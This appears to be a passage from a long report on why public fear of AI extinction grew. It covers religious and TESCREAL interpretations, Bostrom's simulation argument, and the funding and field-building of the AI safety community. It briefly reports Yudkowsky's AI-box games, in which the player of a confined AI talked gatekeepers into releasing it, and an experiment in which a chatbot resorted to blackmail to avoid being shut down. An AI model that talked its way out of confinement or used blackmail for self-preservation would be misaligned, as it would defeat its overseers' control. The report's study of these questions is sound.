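Geraci believes that these writers inherited their hopes from Judaism and Christianity. But people everywhere fear death and could develop similar hopes independently, so Geraci looked at Japan, where Shinto priests blessed early factory robots and writers on robotics tended to treat robots as part of a sacred natural world. This suggests that the technology alone does not make people long to leave the body. Geraci thought the Japanese comparison needed considerably more data.

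The idea of the singularity attracted technologists. In a survey that Geraci advertised on a robotics website and elsewhere, 30% of the robot enthusiasts who responded had read at least one of the Apocalyptic AI books, although people who liked the subject may have been more likely to answer. More than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on the first graduate course at Singularity University, a private school that Kurzweil co-founded. But at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people told Geraci they had never discussed such ideas.

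Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, complained that computer science departments had as many singularity books as evangelical bookshops had pictures of the Rapture, when Christ is supposed to carry believers up to heaven. Other sceptics joke about "the rapture of the nerds", which Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross used as the title of a 2012 novel.

In *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), Ruby Thelot extends the comparison from the hope of paradise to the fear of extinction. Thelot describes a pattern common to millenarian movements, whose members expect a catastrophe to bring about a perfect age. The pattern starts with a corrupt world and a prophecy, continues with trials and a threat to human survival, and ends with a rescue and a utopia. In the AI version, lost jobs are the trials, superintelligence is the threat, and the rescuer is a researcher who solves the alignment problem of making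 an AI system pursue what its makers intend. Thelot notes that people have publicly predicted the end of the world more than 200 times, and concludes that the warnings about AI matter less for policy than as an expression of ancient anxieties.

Past failed prophecies are a good reason to ask for strong evidence, but neither they nor the story's likeness to religion is a reason to ignore the evidence. Thelot's example of the secular form of threat and rescue is an asteroid that scientists divert at the last moment. An astronomer who had really found such an asteroid would issue a warning that fitted the same pattern, and it would be a mistake to reject the warning for that reason, because it would be true. Geraci avoids this mistake by leaving open whether the predictions are accurate. The likeness still matters in a weaker way. If people find a story attractive whether or not it is true,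 the number who believe it is poor evidence for it, and the arguments have to be judged on their merits.

### The TESCREAL thesis

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the hope and the fear to one family of ideas, which they named TESCREAL after transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want people to use technology to go beyond human biological limits, and extropians were an early transhumanist group. Singularitarians want to bring about the singularity, and cosmists want to spread intelligence through space. Rationalists are a network that grew around blogs such as LessWrong, effective altruists look for the ways to do the most good, and longtermists treat the long-run future as a key moral priority. Torres promoted longtermism for about a decade before turning against it.

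The two coined the acronym while writing a paper together, as Torres (2023) explained in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from the research institute that Gebru founded, and a summary by Jaiswal (2025) present the paper's argument, which Torres has developed in articles. It has five main steps:

1. Transhumanism grew out of eugenics, the movement to "improve" humanity by controlling who has children. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a prominent eugenicist.
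2. The other movements grew out of transhumanism or share many of its leading figures and aims.
3. Together they offer one vision of the future, in which enhanced "posthumans" settle space and build computers that house trillions of happy digital people.
4. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do whatever a human mind can, is the way to get there. With the right goals it brings utopia, and with the wrong ones it kills everyone.
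5. People who hold this vision have great wealth and influence in technology, which helps explain both the race to build AGI and the talk of extinction.

The history in the first step is sound, but it is weak evidence about people today. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who founded much of modern statistics, were also eugenicists, and a statistician today need not share their aims.

The third and fourth steps fit some prominent people well. Musk has called longtermism "a close match for my philosophy" (Torres, *'Before It's Too Late, Buddy'*, Truthdig, 2023). When someone asked Yudkowsky how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI, he replied that enough should survive to keep humanity going, since there would then still be "a chance of reaching the stars someday". He fears extinction partly because humanity would lose that future.

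But people can fear AI without sharing the vision. Turing said in 1951, six years before Huxley's essay, that he expected machines to take control. The argument that a superintelligence might kill everyone doesn't involve posthumans or space, and parents who want their children to grow old have enough reason to care whether it is right.

Gebru and Torres also group together people who want opposite things. Marc Andreessen, an investor who wants AI to advance faster, once called himself a "TESCREAList" on Twitter, while Yudkowsky wants an international ban that states would enforce with military strikes if necessary. A shared intellectual ancestry might explain why both men think AGI is so important, but it cannot explain why the public listened more to one of them than to the other.

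Geraci's later work supports this distinction. In *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity*, an excerpt from a book about AI in India and the United States, he argues that apocalyptic believers are optimists because they expect a better world to follow the end of this one. He says the disaster films that people call apocalyptic are really "eschatological", meaning they are only about the end. By that test, Kurzweil's forecast is apocalyptic and a forecast that AI will kill everyone is not. Someone who believes AI will bring either paradise or extinction still has something like a heaven and a hell, but many people who worry about AI have never expected the paradise.

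### What 81 academic papers assume

Bareis and colleagues looked for hidden assumptions in peer-reviewed writing about AI and existential risk. They searched two large academic databases in September 2024 and found 233 entries. Removing duplicates and papers that did not fit left 81, and at least two of the three researchers read each one.

Bareis and colleagues found that some papers expressed an "almost messianic confidence" that machines would match or surpass the human mind. A considerable proportion linked the loss of control to consciousness, sentience or similar states without showing how a machine could acquire them. Many calculated probabilities or dates. One, for example, argued that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Bareis and colleagues believe that such numbers make speculation look objective and make readers feel pressure to act.

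The word "messianic" should be treated with some caution, because Bareis and colleagues do not count how many papers deserve it, and a different group of readers might have chosen differently. Many probability estimates are also unlike religious faith. The median AI researcher gives an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance, which is probably too little confidence for a prophet to attract many followers.

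Their most useful finding is that almost none of the papers discuss the chips, money, data centres and political conditions that AI depends on. For the reasons Thorstad gives, this is a serious gap in any forecast of rapid growth. It matters less in a paper that is only about what would happen if somebody built a superintelligence.

The sample also misses much of the debate, because most of it took place in books, blogs and commentaries that academic databases don't cover. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that critics, too, seem to publish elsewhere. They note that some of the strongest claims now come from distinguished computer scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Both made their names developing the technology behind modern AI, not in transhumanist circles, so an inherited faith is a poor explanation for their alarm.

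### Early believers and the later public

The religious interpretation best fits the people who took up the idea of the singularity early. It explains why engineers who did not believe in God could be drawn to a promise of eternal life when Kurzweil put it in terms of calculations per second.

The view that the singularity story is a form of religion also makes sense of the attention to dates. Kurzweil, born in 1948, would be 97 in 2045. He expects people who look after their health to reach "longevity escape velocity" between 2029 and 2035, after which medicine would add more than a year to their remaining lives every year. Anyone who hopes to escape death that way needs to know whether the medicine will come in time. Engineers also set dates because they have to plan products years ahead, but few products matter so much to the person making the forecast.

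The religious interpretation doesn't explain why public interest jumped when it did. Apocalyptic belief is more than two thousand years old, and Kurzweil's story was widely publicized long before ChatGPT. Rolling Stone profiled him in 2009, and a film about him sold out at the Tribeca festival that year. Yet few Americans named AI as a possible cause of extinction in December 2022. The share who name it has since more than tripled, while the country's religious heritage has stayed much the same.

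The political pattern also fits poorly with the religious explanation. American conservatives are more religious than liberals on average, so if the worry came directly from Christianity, they should have been at least as likely to develop it. Instead, concern has grown among liberals since 2023 and barely changed among conservatives. Secular people may have a greater need for a substitute for religion, but liberals were already more secular in 2023, so this doesn't by itself explain why their concern has grown since then.

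Most of the public had no prophecy of the singularity in mind when ChatGPT appeared. A defender of the religious reading could answer that ChatGPT looked like a prophecy coming true, and it may have to people who had read Kurzweil. But even for them, the singularity story felt urgent only once there was a working machine.

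## Why the simulation argument appealed to technologists

Several years before ChatGPT, some of the best-known people in technology were discussing whether the whole visible world might be a program running on someone else's computer. The idea is old, but the modern argument for it comes from Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who defined existential risk. In *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, drafted in 2001 and published in a journal in 2003, Bostrom (2001) argued that anyone who expects humanity to have a great technological future has to take the possibility seriously, though he did not try to prove that people live in a simulation.

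### Three alternatives and a fraction

In the paper, a "posthuman" civilisation is one that has developed most of the technology that physics allows. An ancestor simulation is a computer simulation of people like that civilisation's own forebears, detailed enough that the people in it are conscious. Bostrom's conclusion is that at least one of these statements is true:

1. Almost all civilisations at our stage die out, or stop developing, before they become posthuman.
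2. Almost no posthuman civilisation runs a significant number of ancestor simulations.
3. We almost certainly live in a simulation.

Bostrom's argument needs two assumptions. The first, which philosophers call substrate independence, is that a mind can run on any hardware that carries out the right computations, so a computer could be conscious just as a brain is. The second is that posthuman civilisations would have computing power to spare. Bostrom estimated that running one brain would take between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second, a range that includes Kurzweil's estimate. If 100 billion people have each lived for 50 years, simulating all their thoughts would take roughly 10³⁷ operations at the higher figure. Bostrom estimated that a computer with the mass of a planet could do 10⁴² operations per second, so it could simulate all those lives in about 15 millionths of a second, not counting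 their surroundings.

The rest is counting. Four quantities matter:

- fₚ is the fraction of civilisations at our stage that become posthuman.
- fᵢ is the fraction of posthuman civilisations that run ancestor simulations.
- Nᵢ is the average number of ancestor simulations that each of those civilisations runs.
- H is the average number of people who live in a civilisation before it becomes posthuman.

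For every real civilisation there are H real people. If each simulation contains as many people as a real history does, there are also, on average, fₚ × fᵢ × Nᵢ × H simulated people. The fraction of all people who are simulated, fₛᵢₘ, is the second number divided by the sum of the two. H cancels out, which leaves:

fₛᵢₘ = (fₚ × fᵢ × Nᵢ) / (fₚ × fᵢ × Nᵢ + 1)

For example, suppose one civilisation in a hundred becomes posthuman, and one in ten of those runs a million ancestor simulations. Only one civilisation in a thousand then simulates anybody, but there are still 1,000 simulations for every real civilisation. If each simulation has as many people as a real civilisation, about 99.9% of people (1,000/1,001) are simulated. In Bostrom's view, people who cannot tell from their own experience whether they are simulated should match their confidence to that fraction.

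| Civilisations that run simulations | Simulations each | Fraction of people who are simulated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 million | 50% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 million | 0.1% |

### The link with extinction

The fraction is low only in the last row, where hardly any civilisations run simulations. This happens if nearly all of them fail before they can, or if nearly all the survivors have no interest in simulating their past.

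An ordinary risk of extinction makes almost no difference. If AI destroyed half of the civilisations that would otherwise have run simulations, the figure in the first row would fall from 99.9% to 99.8%. The first alternative is true only if something stops nearly every civilisation. The paper suggests a dangerous technology that everyone eventually discovers, such as self-replicating microscopic machines that feed on living matter. It also allows for civilisations that collapse or stay near our present level for a long time before they die out.

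Bostrom (2025) explains in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* that if people found a hazard that destroys practically every advanced civilisation, it would become more probable that almost all civilisations die out before reaching technological maturity, and less probable that we live in a simulation. The reverse would happen if humanity came close to technological maturity with no such hazard in sight. Someone who becomes convinced that superintelligence kills nearly everyone who builds it therefore has less reason to think she is simulated, unless she also expects the machines to run simulations of their makers.

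A simulation would bring a danger of its own, which Bostrom ranked just above AI in 2002: whoever runs it could switch it off.

### From *The Matrix* to Silicon Valley

*The Matrix* (1999) had made the basic idea familiar before the argument appeared. In *The Simulation Argument*, a newspaper article published the month the film's first sequel came out, Bostrom (2003) credited the film with making unphilosophical people think about the nature of reality. In the film, machines keep human brains in tanks to produce power. Bostrom called this plot ridiculous and offered his own scenario as more plausible.

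Bostrom first aimed the simulation argument at transhumanists. The abstract of his 2001 draft challenges the "transhumanist dogma" that our descendants have a significant chance of becoming posthumans who run ancestor simulations. He argued that this belief is false unless we are already in a simulation. Transhumanists mostly accepted that minds could run on computers and that computing power would keep growing, so they already agreed with most of his assumptions.

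The idea reached the news repeatedly in 2016. Scientific American's *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?* reported that the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson put the odds of a simulation at 50-50 in April, while moderating a debate at the American Museum of Natural History in New York. To explain his estimate, he pointed out that humans are much smarter than chimpanzees despite sharing most of their DNA, and imagined a being that much smarter than us. This reasoning had little to do with Bostrom's fraction.

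In June, Musk told a technology conference that the odds of our living in "base reality", the world that no computer is running, were one in billions. He argued that video games had gone in forty years from two rectangles and a dot to realistic worlds shared by millions of players, and that if they kept improving at any rate at all, they would become impossible to tell from reality. He added that people should hope he was right, since otherwise some calamity would probably end civilisation first.

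Musk is far more confident than the argument justifies. He would have to be just as sure that the first two alternatives are false, and nobody has evidence that strong about the fate of civilisations. Bostrom gives the third alternative a "substantial probability" but prefers not to name a number. He has noticed that people who accept the argument often say it is obvious which alternative is true, but disagree about which one.

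That October, the journalist Tad Friend wrote in a New Yorker profile of Altman that many people in Silicon Valley were "obsessed with the simulation hypothesis". He also wrote that two technology billionaires had secretly engaged scientists to work on breaking humanity out of the simulation. Business Insider's *Tech billionaires are asking scientists for help* brought that claim to a wider audience. Friend did not identify the billionaires or describe the work, so the story is weak evidence of what technologists believed. Bostrom advises against any such project. He compares it to trying to set off a nuclear explosion by smashing two rocks together, which would not work and would be even more foolish if it could.

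The philosopher David Chalmers wrote a book on the subject, *Reality+* (2022). He argued that we cannot know we are not in a simulation, and that being in one would matter less than people suppose. In his view, a table in a simulated world is a real table made of bits. Critics, at least, still associate the idea with rich technologists. In 2026 Michael Marshall, the editor of The Skeptic, wrote an article there whose headline begins *Our universe is not just a computer simulation* and goes on to mention "the billionaires of Big Tech".

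No survey or search data establishes that interest in the simulation argument grew among technologists in general or the public. The closest evidence is a census of readers of LessWrong, the rationalist blog. *2011 Survey Results* reports the answers of 1,090 people, about a third of them computer scientists. The median probability they gave that we live in a simulation was 5%, and the mean was 19% because a minority gave high figures. The median was 10% in 2023 and 15% in 2024, but only 219 people answered the question in 2024, all of them volunteers, and the readership had changed since 2011. The census also measures what people believe rather than how much attention they pay to the idea.

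### Objections

Simulating a universe might take more computing power than any civilisation could have. In a 2025 paper, the astrophysicist Franco Vazza calculated that the energy needed would be impossibly large. Bostrom argues that nobody needs to simulate every atom. A computer game draws only what the player can see, and some games generate the landscape as the player walks into it. Simulators could likewise fill in the details of distant stars and the insides of rocks only when somebody looked through a telescope or microscope. If a person noticed a mistake, the simulators could edit her memory or restart from an earlier point. Even if full simulations were possible, partial ones would outnumber them, because the same computer could run many more.

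Vazza had also considered a coarse simulation of the Earth alone and found it too demanding. But that version still calculates physics across the planet, while Bostrom's simulators would need only to produce convincing experiences. Bostrom's reply works, but it protects the hypothesis without adding a new reason to believe it, because experiments can't rule out simulators who can fake any measurement and erase any memory.

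A related worry is that simulated civilisations could run their own simulations, each requiring more computing power. Bostrom answers that the simulators could stop a simulated civilisation from using too much computing power, or end that civilisation soon after it did so. Most civilisations would then be simulated without ever running simulations themselves.

Other critics reject substrate independence. They argue that a simulated brain feels nothing, just as a simulated storm makes nobody wet. If they are right, all three of Bostrom's alternatives could be false at once. Civilisations might survive and run billions of simulations, but nobody in them would be conscious. Since we know that we are conscious, we would know that we were not simulated.

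Bostrom assumes substrate independence without defending it at length. Chalmers defends it with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a woman's brain cells one by one with chips that send the same signals to their neighbours, until her whole brain is electronic. She behaves the same throughout and keeps saying she feels fine. If consciousness depends on living cells, it must either vanish when one particular cell is replaced or fade while she insists it hasn't. Chalmers finds both hard to believe. Someone who thinks consciousness is biological can accept the second and say she is mistaken, so the disagreement remains open.

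A third group of objections holds that we may belong to an early generation, before the billions of simulated people exist. The podcaster Joe Rogan pressed this point on Bostrom for much of a long interview in 2019. Bostrom answers that nobody, real or simulated, can tell which generation they are in, and that if everyone guessed they came early, almost everyone would be wrong.

A different problem with the counting is that it takes for granted that somebody will run simulations. The astronomer David Kipping took account of this uncertainty. Kipping (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, calculated that the chance of our being simulated is below 50%, however many simulations there might be. Scientific American's *Do We Live in a Simulation?* explains the main steps:

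1. There are two hypotheses. Either there are no simulations, or there is one base reality with simulations in it.
2. With no evidence for either, each gets a probability of one half.
3. If the first is true, the chance that we are simulated is zero. If the second is true, the chance is high but less than one, because we could still be in base reality.
4. The average of the two is therefore less than one half.

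In a simple version with 1,000 simulated worlds and one real one, the result is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1,000/1,001, or about 49.95%. The second step is the weak one. Someone who gave each of Bostrom's three alternatives an equal chance would start at one third and end near one third. Kipping's result is a good answer to Musk, but it does not contradict Bostrom, who never claimed that the third alternative was true.

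Some philosophers think the argument undermines itself. The evidence that computers could become so powerful comes from observing this world, and if this world is a simulation, those observations may reveal nothing about the computers outside it. *Simulation Expectation*, which offers a version of the argument meant to escape this problem, credits forms of the objection to Birch and to Crawford. Bostrom replies that if we are in a simulation, the third alternative is true, and if we are not, our evidence is sound and the original reasoning applies. Either way, at least one of the three alternatives holds. But this reply doesn't justify the 99.9% figure, which depends on trusting estimates about machines that a simulated person could never inspect.

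### A creation story or a familiar technology

The argument may appeal to secular engineers because it gives them a creation story, much as critics say the singularity gives them a heaven. Bostrom himself drew several parallels with religion. The simulators would have made the world, and they could watch everything in it and suspend its laws. They could also give people an afterlife in another simulation and reward good behaviour there. Bostrom recalls a lifelong atheist who called it the best argument for God he had ever heard and immediately became an agnostic.

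The 2011 LessWrong census is at least compatible with this explanation. Nearly three quarters of respondents called themselves atheists who were not spiritual. The respondents' median probability was zero for a supernatural creator and 5% for a simulation. These readers found a creator made of ordinary matter easier to accept than a god, though a typical answer of 5% is far from faith. Believing in a simulation also requires very little of anyone. Bostrom advises people who suspect that they are simulated to brush their teeth, get enough sleep and be kind.

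A simpler explanation, which does not require engineers to have an unmet religious need, is that the argument may fit their experience of building virtual worlds. A programmer who has written a game already knows that a world can look complete when most of it is missing, an idea many other people find hard to accept. Musk reasoned from the history of video games, and Bostrom uses graphics software to answer the objection that a simulation would need too much computing power.

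A survey could decide between the two explanations by comparing game developers with equally secular engineers who work on bridges or engines. If familiarity explains the appeal, the game developers should take the idea more seriously. The LessWrong census did not report its answers by profession, so for now the simpler explanation is better mainly because it assumes less.

Neither explanation shows why billionaires in particular would be drawn to the idea. Under the heading "What if one is Elon Musk?", Bostrom suggests that extraordinarily successful people may find it hard to believe they reached their position by chance. Simulators would presumably be more interested in historic figures than in average people, and might simulate the famous in full while including everyone else only as background. Famous people would then have an extra reason to suspect they are in a simulation. Bostrom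 calls this kind of reasoning murky, and nobody has established that it persuaded any billionaire.

The simulation argument probably made some technologists more used to thinking about the survival of whole civilisations, as Musk did in 2016. It did little to make the public think of AI as a cause of extinction. In 2022, few Americans named AI as a possible cause without being prompted.

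## The view that a small community and its donors built the audience

In 2022, when few Americans named AI as a possible cause of human extinction, about 400 people already worked full time to make advanced AI safe. Many of them belonged to a community that had been growing since the 1990s, and a few rich donors paid for much of their work. Some scholars and many critics think attention grew because this community produced the arguments, organisations and trained people that journalists and politicians later turned to.

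### From a mailing list to an institute

The community began on email lists. The best known belonged to the extropians, transhumanists named after "extropy", their word for the opposite of decay. In the 1990s they discussed how to live longer, freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, and machines smarter than people. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson all wrote to the list.

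Yudkowsky was 20 when he posted "The Plan to Singularity" to the extropians mailing list and two others on 1 January 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. That July he founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who funded it, to speed up the arrival of superintelligence. In 2001 the institute started work on Flare, a programming language for building such a machine, and gave it up two years later.

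Yudkowsky had assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and do it, so the sooner someone built one, the better. Between 2000 and 2003 he came to believe that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. A machine could understand human values without adopting them, just as a historian can understand a medieval code of honour without living by it. Greater intelligence would only make the machine better at reaching whatever goal it had. Building a superintelligence before anyone knew how to choose its goals now looked like a way to kill everyone, and the institute turned to preventing that.

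Yudkowsky also tried to show that confining such a machine would fail, as Vinge had argued. In three experiments between 2002 and 2005, he played an AI locked in a computer and a volunteer played its gatekeeper. He persuaded all three volunteers to let him out. No such machine existed to test, and three games are weak evidence about what a real one could do.

In 2005 the institute moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area, where it found richer supporters. That winter the investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, offered to match donations up to $100,000. He also helped pay for the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference from 2006 to 2012 that brought together AI researchers, futurists and members of the public. The institute stayed small, and in 2011 its offices were four flats in Berkeley.

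Yudkowsky found most of his recruits through writing. He and Hanson wrote for the blog Overcoming Bias from 2006, and in 2009 Yudkowsky started LessWrong, where readers discussed his long series of essays on how to reason well. People who came to learn about mistakes in their own thinking also encountered the argument about superintelligence. Many prominent safety researchers credit his essays and his Harry Potter fan fiction with their decision to join the field, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Bostrom gave the subject a place in a university by founding the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which ran from 2005 to 2024.

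Some of the readers went on to build AI. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote in 2024 that its ideas had heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI developers. Habryka has an obvious reason to exaggerate, but he gave examples that can be checked. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, posted on LessWrong in its early days, and his co-founder Demis Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit. The community explanation is therefore strong for technologists, many of whom encountered the idea there years before the public did.

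### Effective altruism's turn to AI

Effective altruism brought much more money. It grew out of two projects in the late 2000s. In Oxford, the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill urged people in rich countries to give a tenth of their income to effective charities. In the United States, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left finance to found GiveWell, which worked out how much good charities did per dollar. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna then worked with GiveWell to create Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, to give away most of their fortune.

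At first the movement favoured cheap, well-tested help for the poor, such as mosquito nets. In 2011 Karnofsky declined to recommend a grant to the Singularity Institute, although he agreed with many of its most controversial views. He explained that he knew little about AI and that few of the people who should know more than he did endorsed the institute. By 2015 he had changed his mind. After informal talks with researchers and investors who had warned about AI, he concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the problem than Bostrom and the institute's staff.

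The lack of recognised experts on superintelligence counted against a grant in 2011, but four years later it was a reason to fund an academic field. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025), in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, use this reversal to explain how effective altruists claim expertise. They drew on 46 interviews with effective altruists, transhumanists and people who study existential risk, and later added 15 about AI safety. They compared the movement's work on AI with its work on tropical diseases and cultured meat (meat grown from animal cells). In all three areas, effective altruists arrived as outsiders and ranked the options by their own measures. One told them that "everybody is self-taught". Scientists and entrepreneurs working on cultured meat complained about outsiders doing this, but superintelligence had hardly any established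 experts.

The case for moving money from mosquito nets to AI safety depends on counting people who do not exist yet. Suppose a donor could spend $1 billion on nets, saving 200,000 lives at $5,000 each, or on AI safety, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million.

- Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, the AI grant saves 8,000 lives on average, so the nets are better.
- If humanity's future would otherwise hold 10¹⁶ people, the AI grant saves 10 billion lives on average, and the nets hardly matter.
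- If the grant lowers the chance of extinction by only one in a trillion, it saves 10,000 lives even with all those future people, and the nets win again.

Nobody can measure whether a grant changes the risk by one in a million or one in a trillion. An effective altruist who gave most of his donations to malaria charities told Taillandier and colleagues that such figures were "kind of like magic numbers". Others described a gap between leaders, who had moved towards existential risk, and ordinary members. A donor who thinks extinction is fairly likely within her lifetime doesn't need calculations about tiny probabilities, but in 2015 few people thought it was that likely.

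### Ahmed and colleagues' study

The fullest academic account of the community is *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues. As a graduate student at Berkeley, Ahmed had noticed a close-knit group who worried about superintelligence but were not yet mainstream. She told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried began giving the group large sums in 2022, she wanted to see what effect the money would have.

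Ahmed and colleagues describe the group as an epistemic community, by which they mean a community with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. The usual definition, which *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) applies to AI, is stricter. It requires a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Such a network persuades more easily if it can reach top decision-makers, has respected figures to cite, and arrives early enough to set the terms of debate. The looser definition fits this group better, because its members had to build the recognition that the usual one requires. Until recently most academics thought the field "very fringe", the AI professor David Krueger told Transformer.

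The study is an ethnography, according to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), meaning that the researchers observed the places where the community does its work. They chose four:

1. **Forums and career advice.** Members debate on sites such as LessWrong, and advisers direct students towards jobs in the field. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, from an organisation that gives such advice, even recommends recruiting as a career in itself.
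2. **Forecasting.** Members estimate when powerful AI will arrive and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. A number lets people compare the danger with others and decide how much to spend on it.
3. **Research papers.** Authors explain how technical work reduces existential risk. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022), for example, has an appendix called an "X-Risk Sheet". Its authors reason that automated forecasts could help governments make better decisions, which would make conflict less likely, which would make it less likely that anyone rushes to turn AI into a weapon.
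4. **Prize competitions.** Donors offer money for work on questions they have chosen. In 2022 Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that changed its views about the future of AI.

Ahmed and colleagues argue that these activities reinforce one another. A student might read a frightening forecast on a forum, ask a career adviser what to do, join a fellowship and write a paper that later forecasters cite. She might then take a job at an AI company or a government agency and bring the ideas with her. One donor can pay for most of that path. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by a Coefficient Giving employee, lists 80,000 Hours, university groups and the training programmes MATS and BlueDot Impact among the projects Coefficient Giving has funded.

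People inside the community also see the limits of recruiting. *Now what why field builders need more skin in the game* jokingly compares it to a pyramid scheme. Anyone who brings in two people like herself doubles her impact, but if everyone only recruited, nobody would do the research.

The study is good evidence of how the community sustains itself but weaker evidence of the community's influence on outsiders, because Ahmed and colleagues did not measure how many people it persuaded or compare it with a similar group that failed. They also published the study in a journal issue about power in AI. One of the issue's editors, Jenna Burrell, placed herself in the AI ethics community, which concentrates on present harms and often opposes the safety community.

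Transformer, a friendlier source whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, lends support to the worry about insularity. It reported that safety researchers in the Bay Area often live with, date and work beside one another and their funders. Ten researchers who share a house and a donor may all be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among ten strangers.

### The money and the people

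Open Philanthropy directed more than $270 million to AI safety between 2016 and 2023, according to Taillandier and colleagues. This included $30 million for OpenAI, then a non-profit, and $14 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of its AI safety grants gives much larger figures for later years. The categories may not match, but the increase is too large for that to explain it.

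| Period | Grants from Open Philanthropy / Coefficient Giving | Americans who named AI as a possible cause of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2023 | About $34 million a year on average | 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023 |
| 2024 | $168 million | 15% in April |
| 2025 | $351 million | No figure |
| 2026 | More than $1 billion expected | 24% in the latest survey |

Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. The main shortage is now grantmakers rather than money, and without enough of them the money goes unspent. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a new member of Coefficient Giving's AI team would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year.

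Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, is another long-standing donor. His Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $35 million in 2025 and expected to give a similar amount in 2026, according to estimates in the *AI safety funder bulletin*. In 2021, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against risks from advanced technology, received a cryptocurrency gift worth more than $500 million.

Bankman-Fried's Future Fund opened in February 2022 with the aim of giving away at least $100 million that year. Some computer science professors used its grants to take a term off teaching, and Ahmed told Hendrix that these professors had not looked into the ideas behind the money. In November, Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, went bankrupt and the fund closed. He later went to prison for fraud.

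By one count, the number of people working full time at AI safety organisations rose from about 400 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025. The later figure includes about 600 technical researchers and 500 people in policy, advocacy and similar work. It leaves out many academics who study safety outside these organisations, and their share seems to be growing. By another count, the established organisations and funders had backed 5 of 9 safety papers in 2019, but only 150 of 954 in 2026. Software sorted the papers, so the figures are rough. Still, most of the recent research came from people the community's donors did not pay directly.

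### Paying for a mass audience

For about a decade, the donors mostly tried to persuade universities, companies and governments. In 2025 and 2026 they began paying to reach a wider audience, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported in April 2026.

- The Future of Life Institute started a digital media programme in 2025. It had funded 30 projects by the following spring and planned to spend $100,000 a month.
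- ControlAI, a British campaign group, paid popular YouTube channels to make videos. One got 1.6 million views, and an episode of the science programme SciShow got 1.8 million.
- The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks. They had to devote 60% of their output in that time to AI's effects on society, which could mean lost jobs as well as extinction.

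The videos on ControlAI's own channel received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. The group depended on other creators' audiences, which it paid to reach, and those creators did not always share its opinions. Hank Green, who made the SciShow episode, said he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone.

These programmes can explain only a small part of the rise in awareness. The share of Americans who named AI as a possible cause of extinction rose by 9 percentage points between April 2024 and the latest survey, equivalent to about 24 million adults. Even if every view of ControlAI's two big videos came from a different American adult, the videos would have reached fewer than 4 million. The 30 funded projects may have added many more, but at $100,000 a month, the programme costs only about a thousandth of what Coefficient Giving expects to give for AI safety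 in 2026.

Money also could not guarantee an audience. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an experiment in which a chatbot resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped at first, but it reached 10 million views after he replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, based on a detail in the research paper on the experiment.

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

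David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's poor opinion of AI. Sacks takes a side in this argument and has started his own political fund. Other funds backed by Meta, OpenAI and Trump's allies in technology also accuse the safety community of holding back American progress.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies media coverage of technology, makes a more detailed case in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*. She argues that Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried funded the spread of hundreds of organisations devoted to existential risk, and that journalists quoted those organisations without mentioning their funders. "Hundreds" may be too many. The 2025 count of the field found about 115 organisations, including government offices and teams at AI companies, though it missed some. Her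 main request, that reporters say who funds the people they quote, is reasonable however many organisations there are.

The request should also apply to the community's defenders. In *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* (2024), the law professor Kevin Frazier argued that the community is too varied to dismiss as a clique, because its members come from many countries and professions. Frazier held a fellowship that year from Tarbell, which 80,000 Hours lists among the programmes that help people build careers in AI safety.

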